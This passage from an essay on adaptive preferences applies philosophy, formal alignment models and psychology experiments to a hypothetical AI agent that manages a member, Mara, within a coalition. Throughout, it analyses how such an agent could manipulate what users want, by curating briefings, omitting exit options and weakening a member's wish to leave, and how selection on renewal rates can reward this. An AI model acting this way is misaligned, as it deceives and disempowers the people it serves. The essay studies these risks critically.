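A right to leave may not give Mara that ability. Nussbaum points out that women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but risk violence if they leave the house. She thinks a society has secured a right only when people can use it, which often takes money and institutions as well as a ban on interference. The coalition's contract might let Mara leave at any time, but this would help her little if no independent provider existed or if she could not take her records with her.

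Mara could also have a usable exit and not know it. Robeyns warns that someone who believes an option is closed, or thinks she ought not to take it, may choose badly from the options she has. An observer who counts only those options will then conclude that she chose freely. If the agent left the one-week provider off Mara's list, such an observer would conclude that she could have left and decided to stay.

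### The charge of paternalism

If satisfaction is a poor guide to how Mara fares, it seems somebody else gets to decide what is good for her. Nussbaum replies that politics should aim to give people capabilities and let them choose whether to use them. A regulator who followed this advice would make sure Mara could leave, but would not make her leave.

Nussbaum says this only partly answers the worry, because her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning that many people do not use in their lives. Another difficulty is that, although Mara can keep a right to vote without using it for thirty years, she would probably lose the ability to direct a delegate. If the regulator made her run her own affairs for one week a year to preserve that ability, she might reasonably resent being forced to use it. Free training and an optional trial week outside the coalition would be easier to defend, although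 the members who most needed them might not take them up.

Khader tries to reduce the danger by asking outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference to first find out, by talking with the people concerned, how it affects their basic flourishing, and then look for a way forward with them. She also warns of three common mistakes. Outsiders may blame a person's psychology for what her circumstances force on her, overlook a trade-off she is making, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. In Mara's case, they might think she is content when leaving would be very hard for her, or miss that she gave up some control to have more time with her children. People who have never lived with a merged agent might also fail to recognise a good life with one.

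The merged agent could also use the capabilities argument. If Mara said she wanted to leave, the agent might reply that she would flourish more in the coalition and that outside advertising had distorted her wish. Nussbaum's insistence on capability gives Mara some protection, because blocking her exit would take away an option, whatever the agent thought of her reasons. It gives her less protection if the agent kept the exit open but spent a year persuading her to stay.

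In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey argues that Sen and Nussbaum's complaint is too broad because it treats different psychological changes as the same. He defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which people give up a desire that makes them unhappy and that they are unlikely to satisfy. Even Nussbaum thinks we are better off for giving up the childhood wish to fly. Breakey contrasts this with resignation, in which people keep their desires but have learned that nothing they do helps, or that their happiness doesn't count. Vasanti's belief that abuse was a woman's lot looks more like resignation than like a change in what she wanted.

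Breakey also argues that a preference can deserve respect despite a bad origin. In his example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Mara's attachment to the coalition might be like that. But Amy knows how she came to play and can stop whenever she likes, while Mara may not know how the attachment formed or be able to leave.

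His distinction may even help the capabilities approach. He suggests that if people can adapt to many hardships but become helpless when they have no power over their lives, then everyone may need some control over their own life. That would be a reason to care about Mara's ability to manage her affairs even if she never asks for it.

### Disability and the word of those who adapt

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection. Many disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are and would not choose to change. Other people often dismiss this as adaptation, and Barnes replies that they are assuming what they need to prove. Some people who grow up gay in societies that treat them badly also come to value being gay, and we don't conclude that they have just adapted to a misfortune. A critic who treats disability differently needs grounds, other than the adaptation itself,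 for thinking that disability makes life worse.

The same could happen to contented members of a coalition. Someone who has always run their own affairs may think Mara's dependence is obviously bad and attribute her contentment to adaptation. By Barnes's argument, they would first have to show that the dependence is bad for her. They also lack Mara's experience of membership.

A capability theorist can accept much of this. On Nussbaum's account, wheelchair users have trouble getting around mostly because ramps and lifts are missing, and she notes that they finish marathons faster than runners do. A wheelchair user can be entirely happy with her body and still have a claim to a ramp. Similarly, Mara can be right that her life is going well and still have a claim to a working exit and to information from a source other than the merged agent.

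Barnes's objection still has some force. Disabled people's testimony is valuable partly because they can often compare experiences with each other and with people who are not disabled. Mara's testimony would deserve similar trust if she had friends outside the coalition and had tried another delegate. If all her comparisons came from the agent, she would still be an authority on what membership feels like, but much less of an authority on whether it is better than the alternatives.

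### Whether adaptation matters at all

Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring because he denies that adaptation is what makes a preference defective. Nobody objects when someone comes to love the town where they found work. The troubling cases involve some other problem, such as hunger, violence or false beliefs, which would be just as bad if the preferences had a different origin.

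Khader's definition partly supports his view, since it excludes any preference that harms nobody's basic flourishing, however that preference arose. A capability theorist could go further and drop the term "adaptive preference". An inspector assessing how Mara was doing would look at her information, skills and alternatives, and would not need to know whether she had once wanted to leave.

The best reply is that adaptation explains why deprivation can go unreported. If the widows of Singur had complained about their health as readily as the widowers did, a survey of complaints would have been a reasonable way to find out who needed help. Deprivation is the reason to worry about people, but Sen's case against relying on their satisfaction depends on their tendency to adjust to deprivation.

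## Formal models of an AI system that can change what its users want

A merged agent that aims to satisfy its members can get them more of what they want, or it can change their wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum described how people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances. Computer scientists have since modelled AI systems that control part of those circumstances, and have asked when changing a person's wants would help a system achieve its objective. An induced preference shift is a change in what someone wants caused by an AI system's actions.

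### A reward function that the AI can alter

The standard model of an AI system that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. If the reward function stands for what a person wants, the model assumes that the person's wants never change.

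Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything in the person that affects how they judge what the AI does. When the world is in state s, the person is in state θ and the AI takes action a, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ is

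P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The reward for the step is

R(s, a, s′; θ),

so one and the same step can have different scores, depending on which θ one uses to judge it. In Mara's case, s would include the coalition's contracts and the providers outside it, a would include what the merged agent puts in her briefing, and θ would include how much she values independence.

θ would also include what she believes about independent providers. Carroll and colleagues concede that current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate wants from beliefs and moods. The model can therefore treat a Mara who no longer cares about independence in the same way as a Mara who thinks that independent delegates are incompetent, although Elster would say that one has adapted and the other has rationalised.

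The main example is Bob, whom an AI can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. At first Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone yields 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and exposing him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans over three or more steps will convert him.

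The original Bob wants the AI never to do this, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Letting the original Bob report a much stronger dislike doesn't help, since the converted Bob could report a much stronger liking, and so on indefinitely.

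Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energised she will be glad of it and want more. Many people who object to converting Bob would be less sure that nudging Diana is wrong. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the mathematics can treat them differently. One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could supply every relevant fact for an AI that works in many areas of life.

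### Whose judgement should count

If an AI can change what Bob wants, someone has to decide whether to judge it by his earlier preferences, his later ones, or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers, which they call notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose judgement scores the AI's actions |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened |
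| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to everything that happens |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, and the AI ignores all later steps |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer has picked as correct |
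| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, and none may rate the AI below inaction |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to keep people engaged over long periods come closest to maximizing it, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. But an AI maximizing real-time reward is what converted Bob, and Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem is fairly general. In their result, a person has two possible states of mind, and an AI can permanently move them from one to the other. If the average reward per step is higher after the move, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make it, because the gains at later steps eventually outweigh the one-time loss.

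Final reward, which resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, is even more permissive. It gives no weight to Bob's earlier objections, so the AI would convert him even if it had only one step to plan for.

Initial reward looks safer because the AI seems to gain nothing by changing the user's preferences after they have set how it is scored. One problem is lock-in. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will keep him one and convert him back if he recovers. Asking him again every year may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to remain one.

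An AI that maximizes initial reward can also change people in order to give them what they first asked for. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI pushes him to become one. He hates it, with a reward of −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

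Natural shifts reward lets people change, but only as they would have changed without the AI. It still makes Derek a poet, since he would have kept his ambition anyway. The constrained version leaves Derek alone, but it would also forbid much of what a good tutor or therapist does. Both require a clear definition of the AI doing nothing, and there may not be one for a merged agent. Mara's agent holds her money and manages her contracts, so if it did nothing, her bills would go unpaid.

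An AI with a myopic reward cannot plan to change people gradually, but it will use any influence that increases its immediate reward. For example, it may show people clickbait, which gets clicks now but later makes them distrust its recommendations. A longer horizon would help in this case, because the AI would take the loss of trust into account. So designers cannot prevent unwanted influence just by shortening or lengthening an AI's horizon.

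Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), lets the AI act only if the result would rate at least as high as inaction by every judgement the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that it could not improve by one of these judgements without making it worse by another. This avoids having to decide which Bob is the real one, but in the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

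Carroll and colleagues find that all eight notions either permit influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be of much use. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show how each notion can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The question of which Bob to serve remains even though the AI in these examples knows exactly how Bob will react, so learning more about people will not settle it. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people often help friends whose wants are changing, in ways everyone finds acceptable, without any theory of how to do it.

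### Simulated users who want what they expect to see

In an earlier simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such shifts and to train a recommender system that avoids them. Their artificial users repeatedly chose from lists of items and learned from those lists what to expect in future. At each step, the users moved towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy with the items they expected, while trying not to lose too much as judged by their existing preferences.

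This is close to sour grapes, except that the recommender determines which options seem available. The artificial users choose their new preferences, so they look more like Elster's character planners than like his fox. The recommender would get the same score whether or not the users had chosen those preferences.

The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. They then compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement one step at a time, with a far-sighted one, which planned ahead. The far-sighted recommender scored 7.49 and the short-sighted one 5.71 when measured by the preferences users had at each moment. But the items users chose were worth −0.08 under the far-sighted recommender and 1.99 under the short-sighted one when measured by the preferences users had started with. A company that looked only at engagement would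 therefore have chosen the far-sighted recommender.

Preferences also change for good reasons, so users' starting preferences are a crude standard. Carroll and colleagues therefore tried to estimate a natural shift, which would ideally be how users' preferences would develop if they could see everything available and take it all in. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers approximated them with users who received random lists. Measured against the preferences those users developed, the far-sighted recommender scored −1.09 and the short-sighted one scored 2.01.

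Finally, they trained a far-sighted recommender on all three measures at once, with equal weight. It scored 5.28 by current preferences, 6.21 by initial ones and 4.57 by natural ones. This shows that a recommender can stay much closer to users' initial and natural preferences and still engage them, although it gave up about 30 per cent of the engagement, which a company might not consider a small loss. The recommender did well by initial and natural preferences partly because its training rewarded those measures, so the result does not show that its users were better off.

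Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the exercise with a model that had learned how preferences change from the lists and choices alone. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the worst one, the unpenalised far-sighted recommender, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52.

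The simulation supports the claim that if people's wants follow what they expect to see, a system that chooses what they see and maximises their engagement can move those wants a long way. It cannot show that people adapt in this way, because the researchers built that adaptation into the model. They also chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and they warn that not every real setting will be like that.

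The random baseline would compare what Mara wants after reading the merged agent's briefings with what she would want after seeing a random selection of everything on offer. If the agent has been hiding independent providers, the two should differ. But if the coalition has grown so large that the independent providers have closed, a random selection would not include any either, and the comparison would miss the coalition's influence.

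### An invented example: three plans for Mara

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the merged agent can follow one of three plans. Under plan A, it serves the aims Mara has now. Under plan B, it curates what she reads until she wants what the coalition can supply with few resources. Under plan C, it gives her her own delegate for part of her affairs, and she learns from experience which arrangement she prefers. Her later preferences are the ones she would have after the plan was complete.

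| Plan | Score by her present preferences | Score by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A: serve her present aims | 6 | 6 |
| B: curate her wants | 3 | 9 |
| C: let her learn from experience | 4 | 9 |

An agent that scores the plans by Mara's later preferences rates B and C equally, at 9. It has no reason to prefer C, the plan in which she found out for herself. If B takes even slightly fewer resources to run, the agent will choose B.

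Scoring by her present preferences selects A. This protects her from B, but it also rules out C, which would leave her just as satisfied and with good reason to be. Much of education is like C, in that pupils often value it more afterwards than beforehand.

A third rule, similar to ParetoUD, compares each other plan with A and allows it only if neither of its scores is lower than A's. By her present preferences, B scores 3 points lower than A and C scores 2 points lower, so the rule blocks both.

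Adding the two scores seems to do better, since it puts C first with 13, while A and B each get 12. But C wins only because Mara happens to dislike the idea of it slightly less than she dislikes B. If running her own affairs were more of a nuisance at first, so that C scored 2 by her present preferences, C would total 11 and come last, even though she would have learned just as much from it.

B becomes more attractive over a longer period. Suppose B gives Mara a satisfaction of 3 in the first year, when she still has her old preferences, and 9 in every later year, while A gives her 6 every year. After two years both total 12. After three years B leads by 21 to 18, as we would expect from the theorem about far-sighted AI systems. If C gave her 4 in each of the first two years and 9 after that, its three-year total would be only 17. Curation could easily work faster than experience, so an agent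 that adds up satisfaction year by year may choose B even when it could have offered C.

One could also ask the Mara who has been through C what she thinks of B. She may well be appalled, which would distinguish the two plans. But the Mara who has been through B might equally dismiss C as a pointless chore. To side with the Mara of plan C, the designer has to decide in advance, as in privileged reward, that experience made her a better judge than curation would have. That decision is reasonable, but the designer could not derive it from the scores. The designer could also deduct points whenever the AI withholds an alternative, since the model allows scores to depend on the AI's actions, but this too requires deciding in advance that withholding is wrong.

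### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think that ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often. They start from research in psychology and economics suggesting that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so an AI that people use a lot will influence them whatever it does. They would let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it changes that person.

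Kanwal and Tran's model separates an AI's actions from the interaction structure, which covers how the AI presents information and frames options, much like curation in the coalition. They expect designers and institutions to control the interaction structure, but the merged agent would control both that structure and its own actions unless someone else wrote Mara's briefings.

They propose five limits:

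- Inner coherence: the AI should not cause lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not regret the course of events when they look back on it at the end.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind the person's preferences should not grow.
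- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence has the most definite form. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the preferences one would expect with the AI and those one would expect under the baseline, the limits are

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ K,

where δ caps the speed of change and K caps the total. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest, the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention at all.

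Plan B could pass several of these tests. Losing interest in independence might make Mara's preferences more coherent, since she would no longer want something that conflicts with her daily life. She would endorse the outcome in retrospect because she would judge it by the preferences that B gave her. Bounded influence would slow B down, but it would slow C equally if C changed her as much. B might also pass the epistemic integrity test, because if Mara already wrongly believes that leaving takes six months, an agent that says nothing does not make her error worse.

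The empowerment test comes closest to identifying what is wrong with B, because Mara can run her own affairs in C and can't in B. But Kanwal and Tran apply the test when the AI is unsure what she wants, and if the agent had narrowed Mara's wants for years, she might be very easy to predict. The test would work better for Mara if it applied no matter how confident the agent was.

Several limits together could still stop a version of B that each would allow on its own. Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their list is complete or uniquely correct, and they leave open how to measure the quantities in it and where to set the thresholds. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. If Mara had come to believe before she joined that people like her shouldn't handle money, staying close to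 her old preferences would not help her much.

### How an incentive can stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that whether an AI system will try to change people depends on how it learns as well as on its objective. A recommender meant to predict what people will click can make better predictions, or it can make people more predictable. It has an incentive to make them more predictable whenever that would raise its score. But this incentive may stay hidden, meaning that the system doesn't act on it, because its training never connects its actions with their effect on users.

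In one of their tests, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. The researchers added a loophole. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, it does worse on that number now, but the other number becomes easier to predict in the next round. An ordinary learning algorithm did not use the loophole.

The researchers then trained several copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. This often produced programs that used the loophole, although the scoring of predictions had not changed. Copies that used it did better later on, so the selection favoured them.

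In another test, an agent played a game against its own past self and was rewarded only for its present move, but some algorithms still learned to invest in the future. So it may be hard to tell whether an AI is as short-sighted as its designers intended.

In a simple simulation of a recommender system, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation, so the finding is that selection increased it. They also tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

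A coalition's provider could do something similar without noticing, even if no agent itself learned from renewals. Suppose a company runs fifty merged agents, each of which tries only to write briefings that members find clear. Every year, the company drops the ten agents with the lowest renewal rates and replaces them with copies of the ten with the highest. It would copy agents that serve members well, but also agents whose clear briefings happen to make leaving look hopeless.

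### Three designs and the wish to leave

Applying initial reward to the coalition binds the merged agent to the aims its members recorded when they merged. If the agent has a fixed budget, it has no reason to weaken Mara's wish to leave, because her present wishes do not affect its score. It also has no reason to respect that wish. If her recorded aims do not mention leaving, it could ignore her requests for ten years without lowering its score.

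The fixed budget is essential because, if members took their assets with them when they left, keeping Mara would help the agent pursue everyone's recorded aims, and one way to keep her would be to weaken her wish to leave. Members could record a right to leave among their aims. This would give the agent a reason not to obstruct them, but it would not stop the agent from making them less inclined to leave.

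An agent that serves current satisfaction has a reason to weaken a member's wish to leave, even with a fixed budget, because a member who wants to leave and hasn't left is dissatisfied. The agent can offer her better terms, help her go, or get her to stop wanting to go, and it will tend to choose whichever raises its score using the fewest resources.

Whether a merged agent gains from keeping unhappy members depends largely on how it counts departures. Suppose 10,000 members have an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10 and Mara's is 2. If she leaves, the average rises slightly and the total falls by 2. An agent that maximises the average would therefore gain by getting unhappy members to leave, while one that maximises the total would rather keep them. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect in the media, where an outlet's inflammatory content may drive away moderate readers and leave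 an audience that is easier to please.

An agent has the most direct reason to change what its members want when its resources depend on their staying, for example through a yearly fee. It gains as much from a member who is miserable but thinks she cannot leave as from one who is happy. It may still serve members well, since that is one way to keep them. But whenever weakening the wish to leave takes fewer resources than removing its causes, the agent has a reason to weaken it.

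Real agents could easily combine these designs. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies build AI systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being. A company might require its agent to pursue members' recorded aims but still depend on their fees. If it then kept the versions of the agent with the highest renewal rates, it would restore the incentive that the recorded aims had removed.

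Mara's wish to leave could also weaken when neither the agent nor the company would gain from the change. Suppose an agent with recorded aims and a fixed budget shortens its briefings to save members' time. It drops the pages that hardly anyone reads, including the one on independent providers. Mara no longer sees any alternatives, stops expecting them and, if she is like the simulated users, gradually comes to want what she is shown. The agent's score would have been the same if she had still wanted to leave.

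Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because an AI with an incentive to preserve preferences might also try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. An AI with no incentive to change preferences can still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly, because a side effect can be as harmful as a change that the AI benefits from. They would apply the word to the shortened briefings if every policy that was best for the agent changed what Mara wants. In the narrower sense, the agent has no incentive to change what she wants, and an inspector who read only its objective would find nothing wrong with it.

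## Experiments on closing and reopening an exit

Carroll and colleagues built the artificial users in their simulation to come to want what they expected to see. To find out whether real people do the same, psychologists have closed an option, or made people believe it had closed, and asked what they thought of the remaining ones. Economists have studied people who got an option back. None of these people had an AI agent acting for them, so the studies mainly help answer the narrower question of how far people's wishes change when nobody is trying to change them.

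### Reading that a country is hard to leave

System justification is the tendency to see the arrangements one lives under as fair and legitimate, whether or not they are. In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) tested whether people do this more when they cannot easily leave. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, 28 Canadian women in one experiment read either that moving out of Canada would become easier over the next few years or that it would become harder. They then read that Canadian men start on salaries 20 per cent higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame their country for the gap.

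Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), reports figures for what appears to be the same experiment with 26 men added. Participants rated two explanations of the gap from 1 to 9. Women who had read that Canada was hard to leave rated "genuine differences between men and women" 5.23 on average, compared with 3.07 among those who had read that it was easy to leave. The two groups rated "unfairness in Canadian society" 5.15 and 6.43 respectively, but this is weaker evidence because a difference that large would occur by chance almost one time in ten. The men also believed what they had read about emigration, but it didn't change how they explained the gap. Laurin had expected this because the gap did not threaten them.

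The effect on the first explanation is about one standard deviation, which is very large for a paragraph of text. But each group had only about fourteen women. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread puts the true difference between half a point and nearly four points, and small experiments with striking results tend to overestimate the effect. The women who felt stuck also did not become enthusiastic defenders of Canada, since they rated the two explanations about equally, whereas the others clearly preferred to blame unfairness.

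The researchers had made up the forecast, so Canada had not actually become harder to leave. They included no praise of Canada and did not mention pay. If the result is right, Mara might start making excuses for the night-time deliveries after a merged agent tells her only that a new delegate takes six months to set up. The agent would not need to tell her that the coalition treats her fairly.

Alternatively, people may simply assume that a country that is hard to leave must be fair. Laurin tried to rule this out with 62 Canadian women. Some read that Canada was hard to leave, and the others read that Germany was. They then explained a gap between men and women in one of the two countries. If the women were only drawing an inference, reading that a country was hard to leave should make it seem fairer whether it was Canada or Germany. If they were protecting themselves from an unpleasant thought,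 this should happen only for Canada.

| Where the gap was | Explanation rated | That country was the one hard to leave | The other country was hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Genuine differences | 5.35 | 4.36 |
| Canada | Unfairness | 5.50 | 6.75 |
| Germany | Genuine differences | 4.14 | 3.13 |
| Germany | Unfairness | 6.08 | 6.69 |

Laurin concludes that only the Canadian gap produced the effect, because the German differences were not statistically reliable. The averages give this conclusion mixed support. Belief in genuine differences was about one point higher in both countries, and the Canadian rise was not quite reliable either. The unfairness ratings do favour her reading, since they fell by 1.25 points for Canada and only 0.61 for Germany. With about fifteen women in each group, the experiment cannot rule out either explanation, so it does not settle whether correct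 information would be enough to stop Mara from excusing the coalition.

Another experiment in the thesis used the same forecast with 35 students, who rated their support for six programmes for disadvantaged people, such as a soup kitchen and job training. Support averaged 5.35 out of 7 among those who had read that Canada was hard to leave, and 6.00 among the others. Laurin counts low support as defence of the status quo, because supporting such programmes means admitting that something needs fixing, but this is a fairly indirect measure. When she tested the forecast beforehand on separate groups, it made people think that leaving would be harder and that the Canadian government had more control over their future. It did not make them identify more with Canada, think better of Canadians or feel happier.

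In these small groups, the people who felt stuck appeared to excuse their country's faults without becoming fonder of it. Mara might likewise explain away the coalition's bad deals, and an observer could mistake this for a wish to stay. That would be a different attitude, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they wanted to emigrate.

Laurin, Shepherd and Kay's last experiment used the participants' own university instead of their country, measured their defence of it differently, and produced the same pattern of results. Laurin has pointed out that poverty also makes it hard to leave a country, so the people a system treats worst might be the most motivated to defend it. This is speculation, since the experiments did not compare rich and poor people, but it fits Sen's observation that deprived people often do not complain.

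### When people resist instead

Losing an option can also make people want it more, the opposite of sour grapes. In an experiment from the 1960s, participants found a record much more desirable once they learned they could not choose it as a gift. Psychologists call this reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more because someone has restricted it.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. They first tested this on 76 undergraduates, who all read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if most officials voted for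 it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the law was certain liked the lower limits more than the first group did, while those who thought it was only likely liked them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who read that a US ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than those who read about India did. Those who read that officials might reject the US ban said it mattered more, whether the chance of rejection was quite small or reasonable. No version of the Indian ban had a reliable effect. The comparison with India is stronger evidence against the duller explanation than the comparison with Germany, partly because the sample was much larger.

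A slim chance of escape was therefore enough to turn acceptance into resistance. This suggests that openly stating an obstacle to leaving the coalition may strengthen a member's wish to leave. If the merged agent told Mara that she could leave after a six-month wait, she might resent the wait and want her independence more, whereas she might come to accept staying if it convinced her that leaving was impossible.

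The idea does not fit the emigration experiments very well. People can still leave a country that is becoming "increasingly difficult" to leave, so the restriction was not absolute by the 2012 definition, and people should have resisted it. The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. The speed-limit and phone experiments asked about the restriction or the freedom it took away, while the emigration experiments asked about pay and other matters unrelated to emigration. The Canadian women might have valued emigration more after reading the forecast and still have been less critical of Canada over pay. If so, closing an exit could strengthen the wish to leave while weakening complaints.

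Laurin and colleagues add that how people perceive a restriction may matter more than its actual terms, and that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* gives a historical example. When the Soviet Union refused exit visas to Jewish citizens, many of them formed dissident groups and attacked the whole regime as well as its emigration policy. The researchers suggest that the repression was too immoral to justify. But some applicants did get out, so people may also have thought the exit might open.

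They apply the same reasoning to the uprisings under way in the Middle East when they wrote. Citizens might rationalise a regime that seems permanent, then turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. In a coalition, Mara might react the same way if she heard that one neighbour had left and done well.

People may also fail to resist a restriction because they don't think of it as one. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Mara's list of alternatives could meet both conditions. Nothing on the list shows that the one-week provider has been left out, and she may read it in a hurry at the end of a working day.

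### Choices that cannot be undone

In the experiments described so far, someone else restricted what people could do. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied choices that people made themselves and then could or could not reverse. They taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students, each of whom printed two photographs that meant something to them and gave one away. Half the students had a few days to swap the prints, while the other half could not change their choice.

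Within each half, some students predicted how they would feel about the prints four days later, and others lived with their choice and reported how they felt. The predictions did not depend on whether the choice was final, but compared with what they had said before choosing, students who lived with a final choice came to prefer the print they kept by a wider margin than students who could still swap. Only one of the students who could swap wanted to.

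The researchers removed the one student who swapped and six who returned their questionnaires too late, which left 25 in the comparison of actual feelings. Students who knew that their choice was final might also have chosen more carefully. To check this, Gilbert and Ebert had 60 other students rank nine art posters and choose between the two they had put third and fourth. The students learned whether they could exchange the poster only after choosing. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher on average, while those who could exchange it hardly changed their ranking. Again, the students who made predictions did not expect any difference.

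Gilbert and Ebert attribute this to a "psychological immune system" that makes people see the good side of things they cannot change. Someone who can still return a small sports car keeps noticing how cramped it is, while an owner who cannot return it thinks it feels like a space capsule. *Reversible decisions*, a 2013 follow-up with three studies, looks for the cause in what people think about after each kind of choice. Its subtitle describes the grass as greener on the other side and "very brown over here", meaning that people who can still change their minds think of the merits of the option they rejected and the flaws of the one they chose.

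Gilbert and Ebert asked people which version of the poster experiment they would rather take part in, and most chose the one with the exchange. Gilbert and Ebert regard this as a mistake about what will make people happy, but it need not be one, since people can want a way out for reasons other than how much they will like a poster. The preference still creates a problem for an agent that serves its members' satisfaction, because members would probably ask for an easy exit when they joined and might then be more content without it. The agent could increase their satisfaction by making exit harder, without hiding anything or arguing with anyone.

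The difference between the two groups of photography students was still there more than a week after the course, when neither group could swap, but the statistical evidence for it was by then only marginal. Closing an option may therefore do less to make people content if they have already spent time considering it. If that holds for larger matters, Mara would adapt more readily to a coalition she could never leave than to one whose exit closed after she had seriously considered leaving.

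### How well these results have held up

There seems to be no published direct replication of the emigration, photography or poster experiments. The closest support is later work with other materials, such as the work on the 258 Americans and the phone ban, much of it by the same researchers. The 2013 follow-up to Gilbert and Ebert started from the finding that people are less satisfied with reversible choices and examined the cause. Laurin's thesis reports another experiment, on whether the country seemed to be changing, but the averages in the text are in the opposite direction to the conclusion, so it supports neither side.

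Related findings have a mixed replication record. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) led a replication across many laboratories of a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, which Elster thought usually produces sour grapes. Students wrote essays in favour of something they opposed. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would shift their opinions more than those who had no choice, but they did not. Writing such an essay did shift opinions compared with writing about something neutral. Researchers in another large project failed to confirm that a faint picture of banknotes makes people endorse the existing social system more strongly.

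These two failures are a reason to expect that some of the effects described above are smaller than originally reported, or absent. Neither concerns closed options, so they do not refute the sour-grapes effect. The best-supported effect is probably the reaction to absolute and uncertain restrictions, but even that depends on two experiments in which people read about a law they did not have to live under and rated their attitudes a few minutes later.

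### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020) reports a much larger experiment with real consequences. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked for the smallest payment each would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61 per cent named less than $102. The researchers then paid a random subset of that group to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

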